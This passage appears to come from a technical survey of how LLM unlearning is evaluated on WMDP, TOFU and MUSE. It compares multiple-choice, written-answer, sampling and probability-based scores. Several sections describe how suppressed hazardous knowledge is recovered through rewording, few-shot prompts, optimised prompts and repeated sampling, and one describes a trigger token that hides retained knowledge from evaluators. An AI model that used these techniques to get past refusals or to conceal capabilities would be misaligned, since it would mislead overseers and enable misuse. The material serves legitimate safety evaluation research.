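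*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found that unlearned models made more errors on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice ones. Guessing should produce the opposite pattern, because a guesser gets half of true-or-false questions wrong and three quarters of those with four options. Presumably the models had learned to give wrong answers in some formats rather than forgotten the claims. Error rates also dropped sharply when the questions asked for the same claims in different words. The paper concludes that the methods suppressed the surface form of the claims but left the underlying knowledge in place.

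The format of the training data matters so much that it is hard to interpret a comparison between a method trained on questions and one trained on documents. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model with NPO on WMDP biology questions and another with RMU on biology papers, then trained each further on retain-set material in both formats. The models tended to regain their lost accuracy after fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. Because the two models differ in both method and format, a simple difference between them could come from either. The faster recovery with a matching format is harder to attribute to the method.

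The researchers also changed the scoring while keeping the questions the same. After further training, the unlearned models' accuracy recovered to about the base model's level when the software compared the four answer letters. It did not recover in this way when the software compared the full text of the options, using the same formula as the cloze test, particularly for NPO. In another test, an optimised prompt raised accuracy to 53.9% when scored by letter, but only 26.3% of the model's written answers were right.

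An optimised prompt can supply answers as well as uncover them, so an evaluator who looked only at the answer letters could wrongly conclude that the model already had the knowledge. Feng and colleagues optimised a prompt on a small model that had memorised the test, then placed it before the questions for the original version of that model. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although the original model had not undergone unlearning and its weights hadn't changed.

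The answer format can reverse a comparison between methods. For 100 questions from each WMDP domain, Feng and colleagues measured how often a short addition to the prompt produced the right answer. When the right letter only had to score higher than the other three, both RMU and NPO reduced this success rate slightly. When it had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, both reduced the rate a great deal, which suggests that the models had become much less likely to answer with a letter at all. When the model had to write the answer out, RMU mostly reduced the success rate, while NPO tended to raise it above the base model's.

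### Rephrased questions and worked examples

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, changed the prompt by adding five answered questions on an unrelated subject before the test question, replacing technical terms, or translating the question. They report that accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose by up to 1,150%.

That figure is for Llama-3-8B after LLMU, a method that combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changes on other text. The model's accuracy rose from 3.0% with the usual prompt to 37.4% with the most effective rewording. The scoring counted a response without an answer letter as wrong, and the model gave a letter for only about 5% of the questions with the usual prompt, compared with 77% with the rewording.

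Counting each missing answer letter as a guess, worth a quarter of a right answer, can separate the two effects. The table gives accuracy in percent under this rule and the original one. The "best variant" is the rewording with the highest accuracy under the original rule.

| Model and method | Missing letters wrong: usual prompt | Missing letters wrong: best variant | Missing letters as guesses: usual prompt | Missing letters as guesses: best variant |
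|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 18.5 | 25.4 | 36.8 | 31.3 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 14.6 | 29.3 | 30.3 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 3.0 | 37.4 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 10.8 | 21.3 | 26.7 | 28.8 |

For RMU, nearly the whole improvement disappears. Rewording made the models answer more often, but hardly more accurately than guesses in place of the missing letters would have done. Llama with LLMU is the exception. Its accuracy still rises by more than 16 points, so the usual prompt really had hidden some of what it knew. (The other two rises might shrink further on a fresh set of questions, because each variant is the best of many.)

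Small details of the prompt matter too. Doshi and Stickland dropped the subject's name from the opening line because mentioning biology made the models more likely to refuse. They also selected most of their unlearned models for scoring below 20% accuracy. A model that guesses on every question can't reliably score that low, so this criterion favours models that have stopped answering with a letter.

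### Do the letters misrepresent the model?

An unlearned model that often fails to write an answer letter might still give the correct letter the highest logit. Jang and colleagues tested for this across eight unlearning methods and three model families. Accuracy measured from the letter logits correlated strongly with accuracy measured from the written answers, and they conclude that the answer format isn't masking knowledge the models still have.

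Some of this agreement is automatic. If a model always writes its most probable token and that token is a letter, the same letter also has the highest of the four logits. Models trained with the ELM method wrote a letter about 90% of the time, so the two measures could hardly differ for them. Jang and colleagues also gave missing letters 25% credit, which pulls the written score towards chance when a model often fails to answer.

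But their figures for RMU contain a better argument than the correlation. Its written letters (38.7% right, on 36.9% of the questions) did better than its logits did on all the questions (30.2% right), so on the questions without a written letter the logits must have been right about

$$\frac{0.302 - 0.369 \times 0.387}{0.631} \approx 25\%$$

of the time. Where the model wrote no letter, its logits were no better than guesses. This is good evidence that RMU was not hiding answers behind its failure to write one, at least with the standard prompt. With one of the reworded prompts, ELM's accuracy rose to 57.3%, and the logits and the written letters moved together. There the standard prompt had concealed knowledge from both measures at once.

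The result is also compatible with what Feng and colleagues found, because a written answer in this experiment is still a letter, and their scores diverged when the model had to answer in words. They recommend that evaluators report a grid of results across formats. The grid should also include the training format, so that readers can see whether a method does well only on the kind of data it trained on. *Unlearners Can Lie* makes a start within the multiple-choice format by putting each forget-set question to the model in six layouts, one of which mainly changes the line breaks. If a score moves by several points between layouts, it can't support a ranking of methods that are two points apart.

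## Recognising an answer and producing one

An open question, unlike a multiple-choice one, lists no possible answers, so the model has to generate the answer itself. It also has to rank that answer above everything else it could write, including a refusal or a change of subject.

Write $P(a \mid q)$ for the probability that a model gives answer $a$ to question $q$. Recognising the right answer $a^*$ then requires only

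$$P(a^* \mid q) > P(a_i \mid q) \quad \text{for each of the three wrong options } a_i$$

Most open tests use greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable next token. To write an answer made up of the tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$, the model has to satisfy a much stricter condition:

$$P(w_t \mid q, w_1 \dots w_{t-1}) > P(v \mid q, w_1 \dots w_{t-1}) \quad \text{for every other token } v \text{ at every step } t$$

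Suppose that after unlearning a model gives the right answer a probability of 2%, each wrong option 0.5%, and a refusal nearly all the rest. If the software compares the options' probabilities, as in the cloze test, the model gets the question right, even though it would refuse if it had to write an answer.

Unlearning can also have the opposite effect, damaging a model's ability to match an answer to its multiple-choice letter. *Leak@k* gives an example from a model unlearned with RMU. On a question about pairs of influenza genes, the model chose a wrong pair, but its written answer named a gene from a different pair, which was evidently the correct choice.

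Misuse could require a model that can produce an answer or one that can only recognise it. A beginner who doesn't know where to start needs the model to write the answer. Somebody with more training may already have a short list of candidates, from the literature or from another model, and only need help choosing. The benefit of that help compounds over a long task. If a plan involves ten decisions with four options each, guessing gets all ten right about once in a million attempts, while an adviser who is right 80% of the time on each decision gets all ten right in about 11% of attempts.

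### Twelve methods on the same questions

In October 2025, Fan and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods. They listed how earlier papers had tested these methods, and the seven that measured forgetting on WMDP all relied on its multiple-choice questions. Their own comparison applies each method to Llama-3 8B Instruct and tests the resulting model on WMDP's biology questions, both as multiple choice and with answers the model has to write itself. They sort the methods into three families.

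| Family | What the forget loss does | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence-driven optimisation | Makes the forget text less probable | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM |
| Representation misalignment | Disturbs the activations on forget text | RMU, RR, RMU+LAT, TAR |
| Rejection-based targeted unlearning | Trains the model to decline or to answer like a novice | DPO, IDK+AP, ELM |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, and SimNPO is NPO without the comparison to the base model. RR is another name for circuit breaking. IDK+AP trains the model to refuse questions from the forget set and answer the rest normally. TAR and the versions with SAM, IRM or LAT in their names add protection against attempts to undo the unlearning.

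To mark the written answers, Fan and colleagues use an entailment score. A separate language model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, reads the unlearned model's output together with the right answer. It labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and the score is the share of outputs that entail the right answer:

$$\text{ES} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{output}_i \text{ entails } a_i^*\big]$$

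They call this format open question-answering, but the prompt still shows the four options, along with two worked examples in which the reply is a letter and the text of its option, such as "C. tiger". A model that recognises the right option can copy it out. The comparison therefore measures what changes when a model has to write down its choice instead of ranking four letters, but not whether the model could have found the answer without seeing the options.

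Even this small step separates methods that score about the same on lettered questions. NPO brought accuracy on those questions down to 28% and RMU to 27%, but their entailment scores differed widely. The paper plots the entailment scores but doesn't give the exact figures. In general, the divergence-driven methods did better, with fewer written answers that implied the right one.

The models' logits help explain the gap. NPO pushed the logits of all four letters close to zero and made them nearly equal, while some meaningless tokens received much higher logits, so the model would hardly ever write a letter. RMU kept the spread of the letters' logits much as before and mainly changed their order.

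A model that had no relevant knowledge but followed the format would copy out the right option about a quarter of the time. An entailment score well below 25% therefore suggests that the model has stopped answering, and is weak evidence of how much knowledge it retains. The sample output printed for NPO is one meaningless string repeated. Fan and colleagues rank the methods partly by the average of accuracy and entailment, so this failure can improve a method's ranking.

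The refusal methods did clearly worse than the other two families on multiple-choice questions, which Fan and colleagues regard as a main reason for these methods' limited popularity. Their results on written answers varied much more, and DPO did best among them. This makes sense if training on written refusals mainly changes what a model writes. But the pattern isn't general, since the version of Zephyr-7B that Łucki and colleagues trained with DPO had a lower multiple-choice score than their RMU model.

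### Wrong answers with hazardous content

The entailment score treats all answers that don't imply the right one the same, whatever else they contain. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (July 2026), Lee, Han and Yun removed the options altogether and checked the answers for dangerous detail as well as correctness. They propose an alternative to unlearning called Token Inoculation. The model reads hazardous text with a special token in front of the most hazardous sentences. It then learns to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and refuse them when it is absent. The method is meant to keep the knowledge but control when the model shows it, so the provider leaves the token out when serving the public.

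The test used WMDP's biology questions and Qwen2.5-14B, which wrote up to 256 tokens per answer with greedy decoding. Responses that matched a list of typical refusal phrases counted as refusals, and another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared the rest with the right answer. Separately, three language models read each response without seeing the right answer. A response counted as actionable if at least one of them found procedures, conditions, quantities, materials or details about a particular agent that could help somebody produce or enhance a biological hazard.

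The table gives percentages. The last column covers only the 142 questions for which at least two of the three judges considered the right answer actionable in itself. The lettered scores are averages over three training runs.

| Qwen2.5-14B | Lettered questions right | Written answers right | Refused | Wrong | Actionable, all questions | Actionable, 142 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.2 | 42.7 | 0.5 | 56.7 | 45.0 | 88.7 |
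| RMU | 22.9 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 91.2 | 13.8 | 38.7 |
| NPO | 44.8 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 16.9 | 39.4 |
| Refusal training | 1.9 | 2.0 | 94.7 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 5.3 | 87.9 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 8.5 |

RMU and NPO rank in opposite order on the two formats. On multiple-choice questions, RMU's model scored slightly below chance, while NPO's scored far enough above it to suggest that it could recognise about a quarter of the answers without guessing. When the models had to write their own answers, RMU's was right more than three times as often as NPO's. Part of this reversal may come from the prompts, since the multiple-choice questions were in plain text and the open-ended ones were in a chat format. But either test alone would have been misleading about at least one of the methods.

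RMU's model got 91.2% of the open questions wrong, yet 55 of its responses to the 142 most hazardous ones (38.7%) contained actionable detail. Only 14 of the 142 responses were right and two were refusals, so at least 39 of the 55 must have been wrong answers. For NPO, at least 55 of the 56 responses with actionable detail were wrong answers.

Suppose, for a harmless example, that the question is how hot an oven should be for a sourdough loaf, and the answer key says 230 °C. A model explains correctly how to mix the dough, how long to let it rise and when to take the lid off the pot, but gives the temperature as 200 °C. The grader compares only the temperature with the key, so it marks the answer wrong, even though a beginner could bake a decent loaf by following it. Such mismatches are more common when the options are removed, because many multiple-choice questions have a single right answer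 only because the other three options are wrong. Without those options, a response may be true and useful but not match the key.

How much RMU seems to have removed therefore depends on the measure. It removed about 80% of the base model's correct answers, 69% of its actionable responses, and only 56% of its actionable responses to the 142 most hazardous questions. For NPO, the figures are 94%, 62% and 56%.

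Actionable detail may also be false. The judges never saw the right answers, and nobody tested whether a procedure would work. Even the base model answered only 25.4% of the 142 questions correctly, although 88.7% of its responses counted as actionable. An invented procedure could do some good by delaying anyone who followed it. An expert would probably notice the errors and keep the sound parts, but a novice might not.

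The experiment also has no comparison model that never learned the material. Such a model might still write fluent, specific and largely fictitious biology, and we don't know how often the judges would flag its answers as actionable. If they flagged 30% of its answers to the 142 questions, RMU's 38.7% would be close to the rate expected from complete forgetting. Without that comparison, the actionable share is a poor estimate of what the model still knows, although it does describe what a user would receive, which matters for safety.

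Lee and colleagues' comparison of unlearning with their own method favours that method in one respect. They retrained Token Inoculation and the refusal baseline on open-ended answers, but used the RMU and NPO models as they were, with settings chosen for the lettered test. In each of the last two rows of the table, the lettered and open-ended scores therefore come from different models. They ran each method only once on the open questions. With 142 questions, RMU's 38.7% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, before counting any variation between training runs. It is therefore indistinguishable from NPO's 39.4%, but the gap to Token Inoculation's 8.5% is too large to be sampling error. The judges were all language models, and any one of three could flag a response, which raises every figure in the last two columns.

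Token Inoculation also shows that a written test can miss knowledge that is still in the weights. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues gave the open-ended version another round of refusal training. It then answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly without the token and 43.6% with it, slightly more than the original base model. An evaluator who didn't know about the token would have concluded that the knowledge was almost entirely gone.

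### Refusing without forgetting

In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (October 2026) found that a model's written answers could change a great deal while its multiple-choice score hardly moved. His method runs gradient ascent on hazardous cybersecurity text, but restricts the changes to directions that the model barely uses for harmless questions on similar subjects. It alters only part of the last quarter of the layers.

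Ronchetti tested it on 519 hazardous requests, each paired with a harmless one. Qwen3.5-4B complied with 93 of the hazardous requests (17.92%) before unlearning and 8 (1.54%) afterwards, a fall of 91.4%. Its accuracy on WMDP's 1,987 cyber questions fell from 49.32% to 48.01%, or 26 fewer correct answers, so it kept about 95% of its lead over guessing.

The method increased refusals even though it used no examples of them. Ronchetti suggests that the base model, which refused more than four fifths of the hazardous requests, already gave refusals a good deal of probability. Making technical text less probable would then have been enough to make a refusal the most likely response in most of the remaining cases. This fits the result for SmolLM3-3B, which complied with almost every hazardous request before unlearning and with 99.6% of them after the same treatment.

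Ronchetti concludes that his method mainly steers the model towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts, so somebody who has narrowed a problem down to a few options could still ask the model to choose. He also found that, with the same weights, compliance with hazardous requests rose from 1.54% to 15.80% when a harmless question and its answer came first, which supports his conclusion.

The 91.4% figure needs some caution, because a second measurement in the paper, on the same requests, implies that compliance fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, a reduction of 83%. Both measurements record only whether the model complied, so a useless attempt counts the same as an expert one. The requests and the WMDP questions also don't cover the same facts, which makes the comparison weaker than asking the same questions in two formats. The models have only three or four billion parameters, and the paper gives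 no results for RMU or NPO. Still, the main finding doesn't depend on the exact percentage, because a developer who tested only compliance would have reported a great success where WMDP scores indicated failure.

### One answer or many

Greedy decoding gives one answer to each question, always the same. Chat services usually sample instead, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a user who asks again may get a different reply. If the right answer appears in a single response with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ independent responses is

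$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model gives the answer in $p = 2\%$ of independently sampled responses, the chance of seeing it at least once is 18% with ten responses, 64% with fifty and 92% with 128. Greedy decoding will never show the answer if a refusal is more probable at the first step.

*Leak@k* turns this into a measure. Each response gets a score $S_j$ between 0 and 1 for how much forgotten knowledge it reveals, and the measure is the expected score of the most revealing response out of $k$:

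$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big]$$

When every score is 0 or 1, this reduces to the formula above. To estimate it, the authors draw $n = 200$ responses per question, count the number $c$ that leak, and work out how likely a random selection of $k$ of them is to include at least one:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If four of the 200 responses leak, the estimated chance that at least one of fifty responses leaks is 69%. Putting the observed 2% into the simpler formula gives 64%, and that method underestimates the chance on average.

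An example from MUSE shows where the hidden answers come from. A model that was supposed to forget a news item about the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland could still complete the price, but it rarely began to state one. Apparently two of 500 sampled responses contained the price, and at that rate someone who sampled 128 responses would have about a 40% chance of seeing it at least once. Once a response had reached the pound sign, the probability of the correct first digit was 18%, and the probability of the correct last digit was 86% once the response had got that far.

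A model that never learned an answer can also produce it by luck, given enough tries. The paper measured this on TOFU with a model retrained without the forget set. The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one response implied the right answer, using the estimate above.

| TOFU, Llama-3.2-1B | 1 response | 8 responses | 32 responses | 128 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 88.6 |
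| After NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 62.9 | 74.5 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9 | 38.0 | 50.8 | 62.2 |
| After RULE-GradDiff | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 4.1 |

NPO's score rises from 20.6% with one response to 74.5% with 128, but even the retrained model reaches 62.2% with 128. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between the original model and the retrained one NPO closed, which was 69% with one response and 53% with 128. Sampling does reveal knowledge that a single answer misses, but much less than the rise in NPO's score suggests.

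The authors' method, RULE-GradDiff, samples responses during training, adds those that reveal the knowledge to be forgotten to the forget set, and trains the model against them. They regard its near-zero leakage as the best result. But a model that gives the right answer far less often than one that never learned it must be avoiding right answers, just like a model that scores well below chance on a multiple-choice test.

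The average leak rate doesn't reveal the problem because two opposite changes nearly cancel out. On TOFU, 19.0% of the NPO model's greedy answers leaked, compared with 20.5% of its sampled ones, so a developer who compared only these averages would see no reason to sample. Yet questions that looked forgotten under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of sampled responses, while those that had leaked under greedy decoding did so in only 62.4%.

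The sampling settings matter as well. Temperature makes improbable tokens more or less likely, while top-p restricts the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a given share. With top-p at 0.2, if the most probable token has a probability above 20%, no other token can be chosen, so decoding is nearly greedy however high the temperature. In the TOFU experiments, sampling more responses at that setting hardly increased leakage. A report that gives the temperature but not top-p therefore omits the setting that mattered more.

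On WMDP's biology questions, leakage after RMU rose with the number of responses sampled, for both multiple-choice questions and written answers. The rise on written answers is stronger evidence of retained knowledge, because random guesses on a multiple-choice question will include the right option 68% of the time in four tries and 90% in eight. After NPO, the multiple-choice score stayed at 26% and the written answers showed no leakage, but they were gibberish. Neither test included a comparison with a model that lacked the knowledge.

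Sampling also misses some retained knowledge. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing only the wording of the prompt, with greedy decoding, recovered about twice as much supposedly forgotten knowledge as sampling did. Qian and colleagues therefore treat sampling as one of several ways to test whether knowledge has survived. Once an evaluator has allowed for lucky guesses, the leakage found by sampling is a lower bound on what the model retains.

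### Which risk each test bounds

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions gives a lower bound on the risk from people who already have candidate answers. If an unlearned model scores clearly above chance, it can help them choose at least that well, and a better prompt might get more out of the same model. A score near chance doesn't limit what the model can write, as the actionable responses from RMU's model show.

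Written answers bound the risk from people who have no candidate answers to choose from. Correct answers under greedy decoding show the least that such a person could learn by asking once, and repeated sampling extends this to someone who keeps asking. The share of actionable responses is a closer measure of harm, but it can overstate the help as well as understate it because it includes false detail. Refusal rates describe how the model responds to ordinary requests. They don't bound how much it could help someone recognise or produce an answer if that person can get round the refusal.

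The two abilities can also work together. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of producing the right answer in one response. Fifty responses will include it 64% of the time, but the user still has to find it among the wrong ones. If the same model can pick it out 60% of the time, the user gets the right answer in about 38% of cases, nineteen times as often as with a single response. A method like Ronchetti's, which suppresses writing but leaves recognition almost untouched, is most vulnerable to this combination. The calculation requires both scores for the same model on the same questions.

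How easily an attacker can check answers without the model also matters, and the two main WMDP domains differ in this. An attacker can often test code by running it, so for cyber knowledge even a small chance of a correct answer per response is worrying, and an evaluator should test many samples. In biology, checking a candidate answer may take weeks in a laboratory. A model that can tell the right answer from three plausible wrong ones would save much of that work, so its multiple-choice score remains important even if it refuses every open question.

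## Choosing a scoring rule for forgetting

The rule for turning a written answer into a score can determine whether unlearning seems to have worked. Suppose a model has to forget where Ida Holm, an invented baker, opened her first shop. The reference answer is "Ida Holm opened her first shop in Bergen."

### Counting shared words

ROUGE-L, a measure from research on automatic summaries, compares wording. Its recall version takes the longest series of words that the reply and the reference share, in the same order but not necessarily side by side, and divides its length by the length of the reference:

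$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{LCS}(\text{reply}, \text{reference})}{|\text{reference}|}$$

| Reply | ROUGE-L recall | Gives away the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Ida Holm opened her first shop in Bergen. | 1.00 | Yes |
| Bergen was where she first set up shop. | 0.25 | Yes |
| Ida Holm opened her first shop in Oslo. | 0.88 | No |
| I'm sorry, I don't know. | 0.00 | No |

If less overlap counts as more forgetting, the model that paraphrases the answer seems to have forgotten most of it, while the model that now gives a false answer seems to have forgotten almost nothing.

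A model can also score high on overlap without knowing the answers. Before Maini and colleagues trained them on TOFU's invented authors, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 for overlap with the benchmark's answers and Phi-1.5 scored 0.44. These scores could only have come from words in the questions and from ordinary phrasing, so unlearning should not aim for a score of zero.

MUSE uses ROUGE-L twice, in a version that also takes the length of the reply into account. One score compares the model's answers to questions with the right ones. The other, for memorised text, gives the model the first $l$ tokens of a passage $x$ and compares its continuation with the real one. *Replay What Matters* (2026) writes it as

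$$\text{VerbMem} = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} \text{ROUGE}\big(f(x_{[:l]}),\, x_{[l+1:]}\big)$$

For *MUSE* (2024), GPT-4 wrote questions whose answers had to be short phrases copied exactly from the text. Word overlap works better on these than on TOFU's full-sentence answers. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenUnlearning* that overlap on TOFU's answers may mostly reflect the sentence template. But even with short answers, a model that never saw the text can score above zero. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that a model retrained without the Harry Potter books scored 0.30 on the questions about them. Their two unlearning methods scored 0.00, which they describe as complete forgetting, but this is lower than the score of the model retrained without the books.

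### Scoring the probabilities

Other rules ignore the reply and use the probability that the model gives to a fixed answer $a$. The usual form corrects for the answer's length:

$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$$

This rewards a model for making one particular wording unlikely. It needs access to the model's output probabilities, but no second model for comparison.

In a simple example, each word of the Ida Holm sentence is one token, and the model gives "Bergen" a probability of 0.90 and each of the seven earlier words 0.99, for a score of 0.98. If unlearning cuts the probability of "Bergen" to 0.01, the fact is nearly gone, but the score falls only to 0.56. If unlearning instead cuts the probability of the opening "Ida" to 0.01, the score falls to almost the same value, 0.55, even though the model may still name Bergen after starting its reply differently.

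Exact memorisation is the share of reference tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the tokens before them. It has much the same weakness, because any fluent model can predict most of the words in an ordinary sentence.

Extraction strength is more demanding. It depends on how much of the reference one has to supply before the model completes the rest word for word. If the shortest opening that works has $k$ tokens and the whole answer $y$ has $|y|$, then

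$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}$$

A model that recites the sentence unprompted scores 1, and one that needs only "Ida" as a prompt scores 0.88. A model that has forgotten the wording but still knows the fact may need seven words before it adds "Bergen", which gives it 0.13. A model that says "Oslo" after those seven words scores 0. Knowing the fact therefore accounts for one eighth of the scale, and the rest measures memory for wording.

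Extraction strength has an advantage over ROUGE-L when a model refuses, because supplying the first word of the answer may be enough to get past the refusal. It needs only the text and the model, so a developer could apply it to WMDP's forget documents. It is also quick to compute. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took 0.05 minutes for a small model on TOFU, compared with 2.67 minutes for the paper's full set of measures.

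The truth ratio, introduced with TOFU, compares right and wrong answers:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat{a} \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

Here $\tilde{a}$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, and $\mathcal{A}$ contains five wrong answers on the same template, all written by GPT-4. A ratio of 1 means the model has no preference on average, and a ratio well below 1 means it favours the right answer. The rule rewards having no preference between right and wrong answers. It can detect knowledge even in a model that refuses every question, because it compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, however low both are.

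However, correcting for length makes strong preferences look weak. Suppose the model assigns "Bergen was where she first set up shop" ten times the probability of the same sentence with "Oslo". Each sentence has eight words, so the corrected ratio for the pair is $10^{-1/8} \approx 0.75$, which looks fairly close to the ratio of 1 that equal probabilities would give.

The truth ratio also depends on which wrong answers are chosen and how their scores are averaged. *GUARD* (2025) uses the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean. If one wrong answer scores 0.75 relative to the right one and another, more absurd one scores 0.05, the arithmetic mean gives a truth ratio of 0.40 and the geometric mean gives 0.19.

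Some papers reverse the scale. Dorna and colleagues divide the probability of the right answer by the sum of the probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one, so 0.5 means no preference and higher values mean more knowledge. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* uses $\max(0, 1 - R_{\text{truth}})$ in its examples. A "truth ratio" of 0.3 therefore indicates a clear preference for the right answer under the original definition, a milder one under $\max(0, 1 - R_{\text{truth}})$, and a preference for the wrong answer under Dorna and colleagues' definition.

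### Comparing with a model that never learned

None of these rules says what score an ignorant model should get. TOFU's forget quality supplies the comparison by computing truth ratios for two models, the unlearned one and one that never saw the forget set. It then applies a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \sup_x \big|F_{\text{unlearned}}(x) - F_{\text{retrained}}(x)\big|$$

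$F(x)$ is the share of questions with a truth ratio of at most $x$. Forget quality is the test's p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A higher p-value is a better score, so the rule rewards a model for resembling one that lacks the knowledge.

Maini and colleagues chose the truth ratio for this test because two models retrained with different random seeds can assign different probabilities to the same answer. In their experiments, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, both trained on the same 90% of the authors, had similar truth ratios on those authors (p = 0.90). On the remaining 10%, a Llama model trained on all the authors and one trained without that 10% had different truth ratios (p ≈ $2 \times 10^{-19}$).

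But a p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on the gap $D$. If $D$ is 0.2, the p-value is about 0.40 with the 40 questions in TOFU's smallest forget set and $2 \times 10^{-7}$ with the 400 in its largest. The same gap from a model that never learned the material would look like success on the smallest set and failure on the largest, so a report should also give $D$.

The result also depends on which wording of the right answer goes into the ratio. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran gradient ascent on the 40-question set with Llama-3.1-8B. Forget quality, which they report as a logarithm, improved from -20.73 to -5.03, where 0 would be perfect. But the model could recite answers from the forget set word for word, including one about the jobs of an author's parents. When the researchers put the original answers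 into the ratio instead of the paraphrases, forget quality dropped to -31.05.

They describe these figures as base-10 logarithms, but two sets of 40 values can't produce a p-value below about $2 \times 10^{-23}$. The last figure must therefore be on another scale, perhaps natural logarithms. Even -5.03 corresponds to a p-value below 0.01 on either scale, so the test still distinguished the two models. Reading the improvement as partial forgetting would be a mistake.

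As an alternative, Cho and colleagues propose FADE, which uses no reference answers. Both models answer each question 100 times, and each then assigns probabilities to the other's answers:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\!\left[\log \frac{p_r(x)}{p_u(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\!\left[\log \frac{p_u(x)}{p_r(x)}\right]$$

with $p_r$ for the retrained model and $p_u$ for the unlearned one. The value is 0 if the two behave identically. This is close to the definition of unlearning that Ren and colleagues give, and by this measure many methods left the model further from the retrained one than it had been before unlearning.

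FADE has its own bias if the aim is safety, because it can penalize refusals. A model never trained on an invented author will often make up a biography, so an unlearned model that declines to answer behaves very differently and gets a bad score. For hazardous questions, most developers would prefer the refusal.

The bigger obstacle is that forget quality and FADE both need the retrained model. *TULIP* (2026) makes the usual compromise, reporting forget quality on TOFU but plain accuracy on WMDP. On the biology questions, the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* could substitute for the retrained model, but only for grading unlearned versions of that project's unfiltered model.

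### Rephrased answers and spurious unlearning

In October 2025, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* introduced the term "spurious unlearning" for cases in which the scores fall but the model still gives the answer in other words. The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, 10% of TOFU's authors and greedy decoding. When asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, the original model replied that she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, it replied, "She mainly writes in English."

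| Score for this answer | Before unlearning | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Truth ratio (inverted, lower means more forgetting) | 0.63 | 0.34 |

The new scores are low but not zero. In the same paper, a model that had collapsed into repeating one word did score zero. Overlap is only 0.20 because the reply shares just the three words "writes in English" with a much longer reference.

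As an explanation, the paper proposes a "squeezing effect". The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so whatever the target loses must go elsewhere. One step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ changes the logits $z$ as follows, where $y$ is the target token and $\pi_v$ is the current probability of token $v$:

$$z_y \leftarrow z_y - \eta(1 - \pi_y), \qquad z_v \leftarrow z_v + \eta\,\pi_v \quad \text{for } v \neq y$$

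The alternatives that were already most probable gain the most. Suppose the target has a probability of 90%, a closely related alternative 9% and an unrelated one 1%. Removing the target would by itself raise the related alternative to 90%, and the update also widens its lead over the unrelated one. If "Ida" becomes improbable, "She" takes its place, and the rest of the sentence can still lead to Bergen. NPO uses a gentler version of the same update.

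The equations don't guarantee that the favoured alternatives will keep the meaning, so the researchers tested this. They drew varied answers from the original model, sorted them by probability, and had a language model grade their similarity in meaning to the original answers. The most probable fifth was the closest. NPO's answers were only slightly less similar than that fifth, and considerably more similar than those of a model retrained without the data. During training, both gradient ascent and NPO at first made the high-probability alternatives more likely. These alternatives stayed probable under NPO, but gradient ascent eventually destroyed them along with everything else.

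The comparison with the retrained model is the best evidence that spurious unlearning is common. Most of the paper's examples are weaker, because the model could have guessed the answer or taken it from the prompt. In one, the answer is "English", which a model might guess. In another, the reply mentions Taipei and sustainability, but so does the question. In a third, the model describes a book about modern diets and global health, but the prompt included the book's title. A better example is a question about a novel by Xin Lee Williams. The unlearned model gave the title "The Village That Vanished", which anyone would be unlikely to guess. That answer had a probability of 0.17 and a ROUGE-L score of 0.36.

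All of this concerns invented people. For WMDP, the paper's forget score is multiple-choice accuracy, which can't show whether the model can still give the answer in other words.

### Entailment and model graders

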